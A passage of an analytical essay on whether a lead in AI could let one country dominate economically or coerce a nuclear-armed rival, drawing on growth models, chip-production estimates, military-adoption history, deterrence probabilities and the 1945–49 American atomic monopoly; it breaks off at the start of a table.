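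The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs and widened slowly in the rest. After 20 years, the leader in those runs was on average only 30 per cent richer. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, because the gap is still growing, but a 30 per cent difference in income would hardly let one country dictate to another.

The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. With fast-moving capital, extending it from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, while the share in which the gaps closed stayed between 20 and 24 per cent. A longer head start means that a widening gap starts from a higher base, but it can't make a closing gap widen.

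The figure of 2,024 runs reflects Sytsma's choice of ranges more than real-world conditions. He drew values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so *a* was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Because *b* is always negative, a positive *a* makes *ab* negative, and the gaps are bound to grow. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a*, but in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, 80 through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel.

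Whether a lead grows therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI research speeds itself up faster than its results leak out. Sytsma derives his upper limit for a from Eth and Davidson's work. He starts with software progress of about 1.4 log units a year and supposes that automation quadruples it, adding 4.2. He then assumes that half of this added progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying, which gives 0.53, and he rounds this down. If only a twentieth survived copying, the result would be about 0.1. He supports the assumption of a half with evidence that better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of progress at the frontier, but he gives no measurement of how much of the advantage survives copying.

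#### Acting early

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more computing capacity. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and limits on market access to stop the leader's AI from spreading abroad. He reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, introduced each policy when the gap was only fivefold, and checked whether the follower still ended up a hundred times poorer by year 20.

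| Policy, introduced at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided when a is positive | Hundredfold gap avoided when a is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped most when *a* was positive. In that case, strong denial introduced early prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, twice as often as when it was introduced at a fivefold gap. When *a* was negative, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weaker denial lost more of its effect with delay. A newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that, in general, a weak policy started early does better than a strong one started late.

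The poor results when a is positive partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. Medium denial subtracts 0.04 from a, which can be as high as 0.50, so the self-reinforcement usually continues. A follower able to steal the leader's methods or halt its research might do much better. On the other hand, the model assumes that the follower can deny hardware to the leader. The United States and its allies have a good deal of that power over China, but China has much less over them.

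The gap would also take longer to open than the word "explosion" suggests. In the newsletter summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years when a is positive, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years otherwise. A government watching its rival grow that much richer would have years to respond.

#### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so tasks that only people can do never hold up production, and more AI always means proportionally more effective labour. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but that extra AI adds less to income while people still matter to production. A country with excellent AI engineers but too few electricians would grow more slowly than his main model implies.

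Sytsma assumes that the AI is reliable and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. These assumptions favour the leader, since the country that automates first would also be the first to run into such problems. He also holds the strength of each feedback constant. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, some gaps that widen forever in his model would instead settle at a large but finite size.

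Sytsma had no historical data for β and ρ, the two feedbacks that drive the flywheel, so he let each range from 0 to 1. His model measures income and leaves out alliances, trade in goods, and armies. He says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader can compel anyone by force.

### Do more chips mean a longer lead?

The United States has a very large, well-documented advantage in hardware. Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that AI will speed up this cycle as it takes over more of the research. It reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

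These figures match the case most generous to Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. In his middle case, Huawei is below 3 per cent in 2026 and at 1 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated 2026 output at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

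Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI processor supplied with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else on their advanced lines, but most of those dies would not become competitive AI chips without suitable memory. Even if Chinese memory production expands very fast, Epoch AI expects the computing power Huawei produces in 2030 to be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia produces in 2028.

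But comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Chinese companies use American chips too. Chinese buyers received about 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 and 1.65 million from Chinese makers, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia has since told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. The cards it has already sold still work, however, and Chinese companies also smuggle in American chips and rent others in South-East Asia.

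Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Looser controls would narrow that lead. McGuire calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

So far, this enormous advantage in chips has come with a lead of only months in models. Copying explains part of the difference, and so do diminishing returns, since ten times the computing power does not make a model ten times as good. Anthropic's claim that compute compounds into a durable lead is therefore a prediction, and the record to date gives it little support.

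The prediction could still come true, because chips will matter more once AI does most of the research. Chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. With equally good models, a country with 11 times the chips could run 11 times as many AI researchers. When the follower reached the leader's present level, it would have far fewer AI researchers than the leader has now, so it would take longer to make the next advance. This is the most plausible way for the American lead to grow in time as well as in capability.

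If a Chinese laboratory produced the best model, the same arithmetic would put China at a disadvantage, because it would have better AI researchers but far fewer of them. To widen its lead, China would probably have to put AI to work across its economy and invest the proceeds in hardware. Sytsma's newsletter summary cites China's record of building and deploying technology at scale as a reason to take that possibility seriously.

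### Hoarding ideas

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way for the leader to win without a sudden breakthrough or more inventions than the rest of the world combined. At several points in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead, because technology leaked. But if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of four months to three years might be equivalent to 30 years, and a laboratory could perhaps keep its secrets for that long.

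In his argument, everyone can use published ideas, but only the leader can use the ideas it keeps private. It therefore progresses fastest and adds to its private stock faster than anyone else. Its rivals may discover far more between them, but the leader learns whatever they publish without revealing its own unpublished ideas.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, the follower is three years behind. If the whole field speeds up and the follower gains 100 a year, the same 30 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 300 ideas.

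If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most progress comes from public ideas, the lead shrinks, as the time between the cars would if a strong wind were pushing them both. He concludes that faster progress tends to erode a lead unless the leader produces much of that progress itself and keeps it secret.

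The present situation is mixed by that standard. American companies keep their best models closed and say little about how they train them, but they can study the models that Chinese companies publish. This resembles the one-way flow Kokotajlo had in mind, but it may not last, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models closed.

Money is a further obstacle to hoarding. A company that sells its best AI can spend the revenue on chips, while a company that hides it has to rely on investors' money. If AI made the economy grow rapidly, those investors' existing wealth would soon be too small to keep up. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project, which makes hoarding more plausible for a state than for a company. A company could also sell its AI's services without revealing its methods, as Google does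 with its search engine, though rivals can learn a good deal by training on the AI's answers.

For its lead to grow, a state would also have to keep its research secret. Kokotajlo originally assumed that research would speed up much more than spying, because spies have to work their way into organisations. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes further and argues that once AI does the research, no human will hold the important knowledge and no human spy will be able to reach it. That would prevent leaks through disloyal or careless staff. But the model's weights would still be stored on physical machines, and a thief who copied them would get the AI that does the research as well as its findings.

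The comparison with conquering the past has a weakness. A 1939 German army sent back to 1910 would have had far better tanks and aircraft than anyone else, but the industry of 1910 might not have been able to supply them with fuel and spare parts. Similarly, a laboratory three years ahead in AI would depend on today's factories to build anything it designed.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

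A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, by becoming much richer than everyone else. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers how the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output. His argument depends on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before.

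Under ordinary exponential growth, a country two years ahead on the same path stays ahead by a constant ratio. If its economy doubles every ten years, it is always about 15 per cent larger than the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one year and the lead is still two years, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's is four times what it would have been without the lead. With a doubling time of six months, it is 16 times. AI could produce growth this fast if AI workers built chips and robots that were then used to build still more.

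Reaching 99 per cent of world output would take extremely fast growth. A country that starts with a quarter of world output would have to increase its output about 300-fold relative to that of all other countries combined, or slightly more than eight doublings. Its economy would have to double about every three months with a two-year lead, or about every 11 days with a three-month lead. Software might improve that quickly, but factories and power stations would have to multiply at the same rate.

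Other countries would share in the growth if the leader traded with them or if its technology spread. Much of the world's land, energy and minerals also lies outside any one country's borders. Davidson considers trade and the spread of technology, and whether the leader could get resources from space, where no rival owns territory. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the version of his essay published by his research institute, Forethought, describes its conclusions as speculative and tentative.

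It also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead. This is a major omission for the United States and China, since either could attack the other's data centres or power plants long before its own share of world output became negligible. A small economy also does not prevent a state from defending itself. North Korea maintains a nuclear arsenal with an economy roughly a thousandth the size of America's.

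## Whether better AI could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

To force its will on a nuclear-armed rival, a state with better AI would have to turn its models into working military power and then avoid the rival's retaliation. Building that power takes time, and a lead of a few months leaves little of it. The state would also have to be sure it could avoid retaliation, and armed forces rarely have that degree of certainty.

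### From a model to a weapon in service

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that when a new model learns to select targets, find software flaws or coordinate a drone swarm, the government that controls it can field that ability in "weeks, not years". But a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued the same year that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so an American lead of a few months means almost nothing on a battlefield.

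Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use". Soldiers need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and links to older equipment not designed for AI. Many systems also depend on a connection to a distant data centre, which an enemy would quickly try to cut.

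In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces Anthropic's claim about weeks to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing new equipment has shrunk to that length. Ding answers that people have exaggerated the role of AI in Ukrainian drones. Ukraine also already has drone units and factories, and can test its drones in combat. Updating the software on drones an army already flies is much easier than reorganising a peacetime army around a new kind of machine.

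Ding's scepticism comes from historical work with Allan Dafoe. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), an early version of the paper that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on, examines how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Factories gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

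Electricity spread through armed forces just as slowly. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet had guns that a central director could aim and fire together. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because captains disliked a device that let people on shore give them orders. Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888 that radio waves bounce off objects, but radar became important only in the Second World War.

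For comparison, Ding and Dafoe look at the submarine, a narrower invention. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Russia nearly kept pace with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications, because it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners.

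If AI followed the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That is a guess from one case, and Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that countries now adopt new technologies faster. The delay may also be shorter because a new model can often run on existing computers, while a navy that wanted electricity had to install dynamos and miles of cable. But the captains' objection to radio had little to do with installing equipment, and officers may be just as reluctant to let software make decisions.

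#### How the delay shrinks a lead

Suppose one country gets a new model six months before another, and each army takes ten years to absorb it at an even pace. The leader's army will never be more than 5% further along than the follower's. If absorption takes eight weeks instead, the leader will have the full capability for more than four months before the follower even begins to absorb it.

Because absorption is slow, how quickly a country adopts AI also matters more than whether it invents it first. A follower that needs four years to absorb a model will overtake a leader that needs five, even if it starts six months late. People disagree about whether China or the United States would be quicker. The Cipher Brief article argues that Beijing can fold civilian AI firms directly into military modernisation, while the United States ranks only 24th in the world for AI adoption. Ding replies that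 Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that the US military probably leads the world in getting it from private firms. On his theory, an army gains more from a large supply of ordinary AI engineers than from a few brilliant researchers, so the country with the best model would not necessarily benefit most.

Software is the main exception to this, because hacking units and intelligence agencies can use a better model without building a factory or retraining a division. A hacking unit already has computers, targets and staff, so it can use a model that finds security flaws almost as soon as engineers finish training it. An intelligence agency can run a better model on satellite pictures it has already collected.

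Ding concedes that self-improving AI could speed up adoption as well as invention. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their own jobs around supervising the software. A reader of his newsletter objected that he had barely considered the chance of enormous improvement within a few years. That objection considerably weakens the comparison with electricity, since much better AI could itself do some of the cleaning up and reorganising, though it couldn't enable a shipyard to finish a submarine in a week.

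### What retaliation depends on

Iraq had no nuclear weapons when its army collapsed in 1991. A state with a second-strike capability can still destroy its attacker's cities after losing its army and absorbing a nuclear attack. That capability depends less on how many warheads the state has at the start than on how many would survive and still receive an order to launch.

States protect these forces in different ways. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, Britain relies entirely on submarines, and Russia and China also move some missiles around on large trucks. To succeed, an attacker would have to defeat every type its rival has at about the same time.

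Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. An attacker could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disrupt the command networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

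AI might help with each. It could narrow the search for submarines and mobile launchers by sifting more sensor data than human analysts can. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if its adversary's AI could reliably locate its submarines. Better software could also predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, or find weaknesses in a command network.

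Lalwani and Winter-Levy think missile defence is the least promising of these. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Adding a decoy usually costs less than adding the interceptor needed to counter it. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

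They consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. A lead in software would also matter soonest here. But governments defend these networks more heavily than almost any others, with backups that run on different software and in some cases use no digital technology. An attacker can't rehearse against the real network, and if the target discovers the intrusion, it may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

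### How sure an attacker would have to be

An attack that is very likely to destroy any given nuclear weapon may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average, but the chance that none survives is still only about 37 per cent.

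| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 97% |

The target can undo much of an attacker's progress by building more weapons. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, going from 100 weapons to 300 reduces its chance of destroying them all from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. Missile defence helps the attacker. If a first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and interceptors stop nine in ten of the rest, the chance that nothing gets through is about 61 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without interceptors. But no government would ordinarily accept the remaining 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

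China has hundreds of nuclear missiles, while the United States has thousands of warheads, many on submarines that can sail directly from its coasts into open ocean. Chinese planners therefore have more reason to worry about an American disarming strike than American planners have to worry about a Chinese one. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, and each outcome were independent, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of destroying an arsenal of 1,000 weapons.

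#### When the weapons stand or fall together

In a real attack, the outcomes for different weapons are correlated. Suppose everything depends on whether the attacker's AI has correctly learned how the target moves its launchers. There is a 95 per cent chance that it has, in which case every weapon is destroyed, and a 5 per cent chance that it hasn't, in which case the attacker faces all 100. Each weapon still has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying every weapon rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

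Submarines create a milder form of this effect, because sinking one destroys all the warheads on board. If 100 warheads were spread evenly over five submarines, and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, it would destroy all the warheads about 77 per cent of the time. Otherwise at least 20 would survive. An attack on command networks would also affect many weapons at once, which is one reason it is so tempting to an attacker. States can make it less likely that one breakthrough will defeat everything by keeping several types of weapon and several ways to send an order.

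The calculation that treats each weapon independently therefore can't prove that a disarming strike is impossible. The attacker's leaders would need to know how likely the strike was to fail against each weapon and how closely those failures were linked, and they would have no earlier attack to learn from. Suppose advisers tell a president that the AI will destroy each of 100 weapons with 99.9 per cent reliability, but the president thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 95 per cent. The chance of destroying all 100 is then about 46 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the advisers' figure is right.

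### Wrestling matches and auctions

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Until 1945, he explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the population. With nuclear weapons, even the losing side can destroy the winner's cities.

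Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between two nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid by taking a step that makes nuclear war more likely, or even by using a nuclear weapon. The side that cares more may therefore win even if it has a smaller economy and a worse army.

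North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Fearon argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, a country like that could not have held off a determined great power unless it was allied with another one, whereas today it doesn't need such an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make Kim Jong Un stop building his. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he is willing to risk more than they are.

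Nuclear weapons may not fully explain why nobody has invaded North Korea, since nobody invaded it between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had an alliance with China for most of that time, and Seoul lies within range of its conventional guns and missiles, as Fearon notes. The failure to stop North Korea's weapons programme is better evidence for his view than the absence of an invasion, though the programme began before the country had a bomb to protect it. Russia is a second case. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited influence over Moscow on the matters Russia cares about most.

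An auction can also favour the leader when the prize matters less to the target. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins with AI helping to disable American forces in the western Pacific. If China led in AI, such an attack would be a much more plausible danger than the conquest of the United States. It would be a disaster for Taiwan but would leave the American government in office.

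#### Almost disarming a rival

Nuclear specialists disagree about how much a state leading in AI would gain from destroying most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. In the view Winter-Levy describes as dominant among academics, destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

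AI could let a government bid much higher in the auction without bringing it close to a perfect strike. Suppose the government values a concession at a hundredth of the harm it would suffer by losing 20 cities. It should refuse to run a risk of nuclear war above 1 per cent to get it. If AI reduces the expected loss to two cities, and each city counts equally, the government could accept a risk of up to 10 per cent.

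Real leaders don't calculate like this, and many would regard the loss of two cities as ruinous for themselves and their country. But the example shows how AI could increase a leader's bargaining power even while retaliation remains possible. The effect would be greatest on issues of middling importance, where a rival might give way rather than match a higher bid. It would be smaller if a ruling party were asked to dissolve itself, because the party would have little reason to stop bidding.

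### Hiding from a better searcher

Fearon expects the target to respond to each improvement in the leader's forces, and he thinks it could often do so without equally good AI. A state several months behind in AI already knows how to move launchers more often, build decoys, add weapons and disconnect important computers from outside networks. It also knows how to cover roads with netting, an example Lalwani gives.

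Random choice also limits what the smarter side can predict. In Fearon's example, a general picks a direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI can work out the result before the order goes out. A crew can hide a launcher in the same way. If the crew rolls dice to choose one of ten shelters and the attacker can hit three, the attacker will hit the launcher 30 per cent of the time, however intelligent it is. Random choice doesn't help if the attacker can see the launcher drive into its shelter, so its value depends on whether the attacker can watch without interruption.

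Alex Weisiger (2025) applies this reasoning to war in general in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which worked because French and British commanders misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German columns. An AI might have identified the plan as Germany's best gamble, but it could not have guaranteed success.

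*Deterrence under uncertainty*, a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Geist, makes the most ambitious claim about the limits of AI. It focuses on sensor fusion, the job of combining many incomplete and conflicting observations into one picture of where things are. According to Fearon's summary, results in theoretical computer science imply that no computer could do this well enough to make a splendid first strike possible. The number of possible explanations for the data grows too fast, and some of the necessary information was never collected. Lin (2025), in a review with the same title as the book, discusses the problem under the heading "More Data Is Not the Answer".

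Geist also expects the hiding side to use AI. Karadeniz (2025), in another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the "fog-of-war machine", AI that a state would use to deceive its enemy, as one of Geist's most inventive ideas. If both sides' AI improves, the leading state may have more information than before but still be unable to tell which of the new information is false.

Winter-Levy agrees that the problem is very hard but says he might not go as far as Geist. His caution seems right. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and many depend on unproven assumptions. An attacker might need only a good approximation for the particular case it faces. The missing information supports Geist more strongly. A better model can extract more from a blurred picture, but it can't recover a submarine's position from data that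 contain no trace of it.

The objection that the whole operation can't be tested is harder to answer. An attack on a rival's nuclear forces would happen only once, so the attacker couldn't learn from experience the way an airline improves its safety by studying thousands of flights. Simulations would include any errors in the attacker's beliefs about the target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a system that nobody had ever tried.

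### Cheaper weapons and faster progress

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the best recent case that an AI lead could nevertheless defeat nuclear retaliation. Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than the limits of physics have. Strategists compare what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the missile builder has the advantage, but if the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender does.

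AI could produce such a reversal by doing the work of engineers, managers and lawyers. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country with the best AI could then build surveillance systems and missile defences on a scale that no country can afford today, while its rival still paid the old prices. The rival could add missiles for a time, but each missile would cost more than the leader spent to neutralise it.

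Pimpale's figures don't quite support his conclusion. Cutting the cost of the interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence on costs comes from two rocket companies, where research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this would happen because many expensive components contain cheap parts and a great deal of engineering time, but this part of his estimate is more speculative.

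A rich enough leader could also win by vastly outspending its rival. In the runaway cases of Sytsma's model, it could easily afford to spend ten dollars to offset each dollar its rival spent. But a gap in wealth that large would open slowly. The rival would see the leader deploying satellites and interceptors, and would have years to add weapons, negotiate, or take more dangerous steps.

Very fast progress would leave the threatened state much less time to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the most important question is whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than that state can respond. If the leader needs one year to develop a way of finding mobile launchers, and the target needs three to deploy something that can't be found, the target is exposed for two years. The Soviet Union had a similar problem at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. The US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines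 than most people realised, because the Soviet navy was slow to make its boats quieter and change how it used them. The US advantage never grew large enough for a disarming strike.

A breakthrough in software could open such a window without the target noticing. New satellites and missile defences are visible, but a rival would see no sign of a much better program for analysing existing intelligence. The exception to slow fielding matters most here. A state that was only months ahead, but had already collected the right data, might locate its rival's weapons before the rival knew of the threat. It would still need enough accurate weapons to destroy them, and leaders willing to order the attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years after 1945 when it alone had nuclear weapons.

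Measures that protect a nuclear force can also make accidental war more likely. Crews that drive missiles faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its command network may let junior officers decide when to launch. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. An AI lead could therefore be very dangerous to both countries without giving either control over the other.

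### How much to allow for the unknown

Someone who expects superintelligence can answer all these objections by supposing that it will invent something nobody has thought of. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. In his example, one side says that a state could disconnect its nuclear command system if AI could break into it, and the other replies that the AI could perhaps brainwash the people who run the system. Fearon admits that he has no reply to that, but adds that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems.

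He objects that a debate about AI cannot guide policy if it sets no limits on what AI can do. If any power were possible, the sensible course would be to destroy all advanced AI research everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could design safeguards strong enough to trust even their own government with them. People who use unlimited AI as a reason to race therefore overlook what their own premise implies.

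Fearon proposes some limits on what AI could do, though he acknowledges that they are loose. No AI will break the laws of physics, predict a private coin toss or forecast events that depend on a vast number of hidden details. Any AI will also have to work through factories and armed forces, where people disagree about what to do and keep information from one another.

They leave more room for surprise than his confident tone suggests. A careful strategist in 1910 could have listed many limits on future weapons, consistent with the physics of the time, but would not have foreseen the atomic bomb. If AI compressed decades of science into a few years, something comparable could appear with much less warning. However, new discoveries might help a state hide its own weapons as easily as find its rival's, and the leader would still have to build whatever it had discovered and trust it to work the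 first time it was used. It's reasonable to give an unknown disarming technology some probability, and more if progress becomes very fast, but nobody has a method for estimating how much.

If the leading state did gain the ability to disable or destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, it would still have difficulty using that ability to coerce the rival without going to war. It would have to convince the rival's leaders that their weapons no longer protected them. A vague claim would sound like a bluff, but a convincing demonstration would reveal which weapons the leading state could find or which networks it had entered, and the rival could start moving the weapons and replacing the networks that day.

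## What the American nuclear monopoly shows about coercion

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon that looked decisive, while the Soviet Union, its main rival, hurried to copy it. No other historical case comes closer to the lead that people now imagine in AI. During those years, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing it already held. But for most of that time the United States had very few bombs and would have struggled to deliver them, so the case doesn't show what a state could do with a fully developed advantage.

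### Four years and very few bombs

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher unofficial figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*. The forecasts of the first Soviet bomb are from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

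| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC estimate | When US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The same, in a report issued five days before the Soviet test |

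In September 1945, when the United States had enough material for one or two bombs, the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

The United States would also have had difficulty using its bombs, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of the political scientist Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs in the stockpile at the end of that year would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew hit its target.

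American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Truman's advisers thought a Soviet bomb was a generation away, according to the catalogue summary of Gregg Herken's history *The winning weapon* (1988). Intelligence analysts expected it sooner, but their "most probable" date was still almost four years too late. Steury says they relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. They kept to those figures even after an informant reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was producing 30 tons of purified calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year, and nobody needed that much calcium of that purity except for nuclear work. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, but Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured German experts,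 and knew from the start that a bomb would work.

### What Moscow gave up

| Dispute | What happened | Did the bomb matter? |
|---|---|---|
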